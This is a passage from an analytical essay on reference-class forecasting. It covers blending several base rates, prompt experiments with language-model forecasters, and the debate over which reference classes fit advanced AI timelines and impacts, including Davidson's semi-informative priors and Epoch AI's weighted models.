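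Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), found evidence pointing the other way. In their study of private-equity investments, forming a reference class of past deals worked better than relying on a few that the decision maker knew well. The two findings may be compatible, because Green and Armstrong's experts supplied only about two cases per forecast from memory. With so few cases, one poor match could make a forecast much worse, while a larger class is less sensitive to any one case. But Lovallo and his colleagues compared many cases with few, and one large class would satisfy their recommendation.

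With enough data, a forecaster can also build one class from several traits instead of averaging across classes. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, tested this on 21,808 US firms between 1950 and 2019. For each firm, the method finds at least 20 past examples with similar traits, such as earlier sales growth and profit margins, and uses the spread of their later growth as the forecast. Condensing many financial variables into a few before looking for matches improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon. Theising didn't compare this method with averaging forecasts from separate classes, such as one of firms with similar growth and another of firms with similar margins, so the study doesn't show which approach is better.

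Researchers have also studied whether people can benefit from averaging their own guesses. Chang and colleagues cite two examples, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler's *Measuring the crowd within* (2008) and Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig's *The wisdom of many in one mind* (2009). The idea is that answering a question again makes people re-examine their first answer and draw on different knowledge, so the two answers work a little like answers from different people. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason volunteers who returned to the same question more often were more accurate. This research makes the advice about base rates more plausible, since finding a new reference class is one way to arrive at a second answer. But a second guess doesn't have to involve a base rate, and two classes built from the same records may have similar errors.

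### Asking language models for one class or several

Researchers can easily compare forecasting methods with a language model by asking it the same question and changing only the instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 prompts against a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real forecasting questions. In the "Base Rate First" prompt, they asked the model how often similar events had happened and then asked it to adjust for the case. In "Frequency-Based Reasoning", they asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. A third prompt was called "Multiple Reference Classes".

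| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 points |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 points |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | −0.009 | 13.9 points |

These scores use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, and the models averaged about 0.22. In the main analysis, none of the three prompts was significantly better than the plain request. In the simpler analysis, the first two were significantly better, but "Multiple Reference Classes" was not. That analysis treats every forecast as independent, even though all four models answered the same questions.

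These results don't establish that one base rate works better than several, because Schoenegger and colleagues compared each prompt only with the plain request, not with the other prompts. The gap between "Base Rate First" and "Multiple Reference Classes" is 0.007, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.005, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The last column of the table is more suggestive. Asking for a base rate moved forecasts further from 50%, while asking for several classes left them about as close to 50% as with the plain request. Perhaps conflicting rates led to more moderate forecasts. But more extreme forecasts aren't always more accurate. A prompt that told the models to reason in Bayesian steps produced the most extreme forecasts and made accuracy significantly worse.

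Even the benefit of a single base rate was small or absent in a second study, which added two early reasoning models. Combining "Base Rate First" with an instruction to think step by step made no difference to accuracy, and combining it with the frequency prompt improved the score by only 0.004. All of these models are much less capable than current ones, which might make better use of either instruction.

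Schoenegger and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for several answers in a single response. Asking a model to propose several forecasts and select the best made accuracy significantly worse, and asking for three lines of reasoning and the most consistent answer didn't help. Separate attempts seem to work better. The method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) normally adjusts a model's forecasts using related questions. In one test, ten independent runs of the same question replaced the related ones, and the Brier score still fell from 0.152 to 0.138, about 9%. The models and methods differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that several estimates help mainly when their errors differ. Thinking of three reference classes in one sitting may be more like asking for several answers in one response than like making ten independent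 runs.

Two recent examples suggest that developers of newer forecasting systems haven't generally adopted the advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) use almost identical instructions, which tell the model to find the base rate for "the relevant reference class" and anchor on it. Neither mentions what to do when several classes seem relevant.

The accuracy of a base rate alone depends heavily on the questions. In *SocietyBench* (2026), a test of forecasting social events, reporting only the frequency of similar events scored 8 to 21 points below every language model on calibration, and only about 4 points above a trivial baseline. On ForecastBench, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that only one of the language-model systems it compared did significantly better overall than a method that used crowd forecasts and historical frequencies but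 no language model. Many ForecastBench questions are about whether a temperature or an interest rate will rise, and the past frequency of such events is easy to find. This is close to Kokotajlo's point about easy questions, and it suggests that a test of the advice should include questions with no obvious reference class.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) argues for testing the parts of forecasting systems separately, because an improvement could come from the search tool, the prompt or the way the system aggregates forecasts. The same reasoning applies to human forecasters. A direct test would give two groups the same amount of time, asking one for the best single reference class they can find and the other for several classes and their average. If forecasts vary as much as they did in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, reliably detecting a difference of 0.007 would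 take roughly 2,000 forecasts with each method, about five times as many as they collected for each prompt.

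## Does blending settle the dispute over which reference class fits AI?

Advanced AI is a hard test for blending because people can't agree on even one good reference class for it. Blending hasn't settled the dispute. It brings some forecasts closer together and exposes the assumptions that separate the rest, but people then disagree about how to weight the classes. The best-known attempt, from 2021, gave an 8% chance that AI would match humans at virtually every cognitive task by 2036. It deliberately excluded evidence about how AI was progressing, which is much harder to ignore in December 2026.

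### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how advanced AI would change the world. Hanson starts from the history of growth. According to Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated a next stage with a doubling time of one or two weeks. Even within this one reference class, the estimate depends on the method, since dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives about 3 to 14 weeks.

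Other people chose different classes. A user of the forum LessWrong compared belief in an AI-driven intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, it would contain the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, and the lesson would be that people who expect business as usual end up looking far too conservative. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". Each side insists on its own class and neither can show the other wrong, though one class will look like the obvious choice once the outcome is known.

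Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for things like homework. Students who plan to finish ten days before a deadline tend to finish about one day before it, as they did last time. Past assignments are as similar to the next one as they are to each other. Farming, industry and the origin of life are far less alike, so for AI he prefers to reason about causes and accept vaguer predictions.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) contains an argument that also counts against blending. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only steady gains in rating, whereas humans seem to get much more than four times the benefit from having about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees. Each observation is true of a different process, and a good causal model should be compatible with both. Since they aren't estimates of the same growth rate, averaging them would be a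 mistake, just as it was a mistake to average the separate causes that might have ended Biden's presidency.

Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 post that he had given many arguments besides the growth projection. He sees inside and outside views as a continuum, and cares most about whether the categories are well grounded. In a passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), he says he prefers categories that a substantial intellectual community has already found useful on related problems. This is a reasonable filter, and it favours economic growth over "changes in the nature of optimization". But a well-established category can still be the wrong one for AI, and the fact that economists have learned a lot from studying growth doesn't show that AI resembles farming.

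People were already arguing about this in 2005, in a mailing-list thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. One participant proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Another replied that if the reference class isn't immediately obvious, "you can't make one up" and call the result an outside view.

### Several outside views instead of one

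Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, suggested using several reference classes and weighting them by relevance. He thought most people already do this. Someone choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their general liking for Asian food. They can then adjust the result with an inside view. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, they should expect to enjoy the meal less than the reviews suggest. He also wanted people to say "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", since "the" privileges one class and tends to end the discussion.

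The adjustment is harder than the restaurant example implies. As an example of a successful inside view, Muehlhauser said that physical reasoning had predicted the end of rapid growth in processor clock speeds around 2004. A commenter suspected hindsight, so Muehlhauser had a researcher check. Industry reports had warned that progress might hit a wall in 2003 to 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it definitely would. Industry reports from 2001 to 2005 still projected speeds that turned out to be much too high.

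The weights are a bigger problem. Two people who disagree about whether AI is more like farming or the origin of life will probably also disagree about how much weight each deserves. The list of classes also has no natural limit. If three classes get equal weight, one of them Hanson's growth stages, and someone adds four variants of it, that one idea now has five-sevenths of the total. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* made a related point about stocks, where any subset of companies over any period could be a class. He concluded that forecasters should distrust their weights and widen their uncertainty, because they only consider the classes that happen to come to mind.

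David Manheim, who wrote that post, thinks reference classes come from models of the world. To forecast how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might start with North Korean men of his age. A political scientist might prefer dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that class. Manheim expects that in difficult domains, combining reference classes with an understanding of causes will work better than searching for better classes. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about the causes.

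Daniel Kokotajlo's review for AI Impacts encouraged people to use the outside view more, but two years later he changed his mind about the term. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he says people now use it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and gut feelings that something is too weird, among other things. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. People then trust the other methods because reference classes have a good reputation, even though those methods haven't earned it. He also objects to averaging some outside views and some inside views with intuitive weights, which he says is not Tetlock's advice. He still likes reference classes and thinks combining several methods is sometimes appropriate, but he wants people to name the method they used.

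One reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo agreed that this was sensible but stood by his stronger proposal. Either policy would make arguments clearer, but forecasters would still have to decide how to weight farming against the origin of life as reference classes for AI.

The dispute has some partial answers. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), argues that reference classes should start a discussion rather than end it. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of their rates suggests a reasonable range, and readers can see which class a high or low forecast must rely on. Forecasters can also fix the list of classes and their weights before calculating anything, so they can't drop a class because they dislike its rate. This helps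 less with AI, because most people can guess in advance which classes will give high numbers.

### Davidson's forecast from 2021

The most detailed attempt to follow the advice for AI is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what someone should have believed about AGI in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

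Laplace's rule of succession, which counts each year without AGI as a failed trial, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 the chance of success was 50% within one year and 91% within ten. Davidson kept the structure of the rule and used four reference classes to find a more sensible first-year chance of success.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance | How informative he found it |
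|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in a decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two assumed cases in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
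| Notable mathematical conjectures | Records of how long they took to resolve | About 1/170 | Least |

He considered the class with the best data the least relevant. Most of the other classes gave only rough limits, so he didn't average them with a formula. He estimated the first-year chance at between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

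A simplified version shows how the forecast works. If the first-year chance is p, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(1/p + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the following m years, most terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success is

m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

From 1956 to 2020, 64 years passed without AGI, and 2036 was 16 years away. With p = 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/179, or 8.9%. With p = 1/1000, it is 16/1079, or 1.5%. Without the failed years, the forecasts would have been 13.9% and 1.6%, so the failures matter much less when p is small. Someone who gives AGI a very low chance must therefore have thought from the start that it would probably take centuries, because decades of failure can't be the main justification for such a low forecast.

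To blend the two values of p, Davidson sets starting weights that ignore the failures, then updates them. If both values start at 50%, the chance of seeing 64 failures is 61% under p = 1/100 and 94% under p = 1/1000. The weights become 39% and 61%, and the blended forecast is 4.4%. (Leaving the weights equal would give 5.2%.)

This update is sound, but it makes people's forecasts converge slowly. Someone who starts with 80% on the higher value ends up with a forecast of 6.9%, and someone who starts with 20% on it ends up with 2.5%. Their forecasts still differ by nearly a factor of three after 64 years of evidence, because a run of failures is fairly likely on either view.

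Davidson also varied what counts as a trial. With his best guess of 1/300, counting calendar years gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each 1% increase in total research effort gives 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system gives 15%. These two figures are higher because he expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly. His central forecast started with 30% of the weight on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, and gave about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036.

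### Weighting outside views against inside views

Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, blended outside-view models with inside-view ones. Eight staff members at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, weighted five models by how much they trusted each one. The models forecast slightly different things, either AGI or AI that transforms the economy.

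| Model | Type | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors | Inside view | 47% | 78% | 50% |
| Davidson's report | Outside view | 11% | 20% | 28% |
| Economic phase transitions | Outside view | 8% | 21% | 16% |
| Rate of past AI insights | Outside view | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside view | 25% | 88% | 3% |
| Weighted average | – | 27% | 54% | – |

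Cotra's model uses the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then estimates when somebody could afford it. The phase-transition model builds on Hanson's growth stages, so one of the reference classes from the original dispute gets a sixth of the weight here.

The three outside-view models nearly agree about 2050, at 8% to 11%, so reweighting them hardly changes the blended forecast. It depends almost entirely on the weight given to Cotra's model, which ranged from 14% to 83% among the eight colleagues. Applying each person's weights to the figures in the table gives forecasts for 2050 from about 16% to 41%. That is narrower than the models' range of 8% to 47%, but still a lot of disagreement among people in one organisation looking at the same five models. The colleagues can't use the label "outside view" to choose, because Kokotajlo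 had heard people call Cotra's model both an outside view and an inside view, and put it on both of his lists.

Epoch AI warns that the combined figures are sensitive to the weights and even more to the method of averaging. It separately combined five judgment-based forecasts, including surveys and forecasting groups, and got a 25% chance by 2030 and 57% by 2050. These figures were much higher than those from the blended models, probably because the forecasters considered recent progress. One of the groups, Samotsvety, had recently moved its forecast earlier, apparently in large part because its members had shifted from outside-view towards inside-view models.

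### Dozens of classes for the effects of AI

Freitas-Groff's document of 22 May 2023 is about what superhuman AI would do, not when it would arrive. He collected what he describes as dozens or hundreds of reference classes in six groups: newly dominant species, known extinction risks, governments and corporations, past inventions, existing AI systems, and product defects. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%.

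The estimates are so far apart that the result depends heavily on the kind of average used. For the share of species that die out when a more capable one appears, his arithmetic mean is 6.7% and his geometric mean is 0.5%. For the share of resources the new species takes, the two means are 6% and 0.014%, because one input is less than a billionth. At least one of his averages must be wrong, because he gives a mean of 30.5% for AI's future share of the economy when the lowest estimate in that group is 34.3%. He calls the work rough and invites people to adjust the results.

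A reader asked why Freitas-Groff had left out other human species, some of which disappeared after *Homo sapiens* arrived. He replied that he had found perhaps one case in about 18. He thought this too uncertain to include as a class, but it roughly matched his figure for species in general, so he gave the general class more weight. This is a reasonable use of evidence, but it shows how hard it is to keep the weights independent of the results and why it is worth fixing them in advance.

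His most useful finding is probably that the forecasts become more worrying as a reader gives more weight to what humans did to other animals. Someone who thinks AI is more like a new product or invention can now see that they disagree about how much weight that class deserves.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Davidson's 8% forecast can't be scored until 2036. Oddly, his method counts each year without AGI as another failure, however much AI improves that year. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his forecast for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

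AI agents have begun to finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. Davidson deliberately excluded this sort of evidence. He meant the result as a starting point for people to update, and listed the omission among its weaknesses. Raising 4.6% to 50% would require evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The progress since 2021 could plausibly be evidence that strong, so 4.6% is a poor guide to what anyone should believe now. Epoch's inside-view and judgment-based forecasts look better so far because they allowed for rapid progress.

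The progress has also undermined one of the reference classes. The rate of 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures came from a history of human mathematicians working without AI, and AI has since begun to solve open problems in mathematics. A base rate is least reliable when the development being forecast would change the process that produced the rate. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013 about Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, so he expected faster engineers to break it.

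More recent disputes are mostly about causes. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within 2 to 10 years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that middle ground is hard to find because the two sides make very different causal assumptions. A forecaster who doubts which side is right can still average their probabilities. But that average doesn't describe a moderate future that either side expects, so it is of limited use for planning.

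Manheim returned to reference classes in May 2026 in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, where he asks whether technological revolutions harm people before they help them. His own examples were farming and industry. To avoid relying on examples he had picked to fit his view, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it added writing, metalworking, and electricity with computing and telecommunications. He then asked whether one could plausibly argue that each had harmed most of the people it first affected, and got an argument for all five.

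Taking the list from elsewhere was a good precaution, but the second question undid some of the benefit. Manheim admits that it was a leading question, and that a more neutral version had produced an answer with none of the harms. He also mentions vaccines and sanitation, which were beneficial almost immediately. He gives suitably modest odds of 2 to 1 that, if superintelligent AI exists in 2040 and things have turned out at least moderately well, people will widely agree there was a period when AI did more harm than good. He notes that the reference class is very small and isn't sure it is the right one. He suggests the emergence of a smarter species as an alternative.
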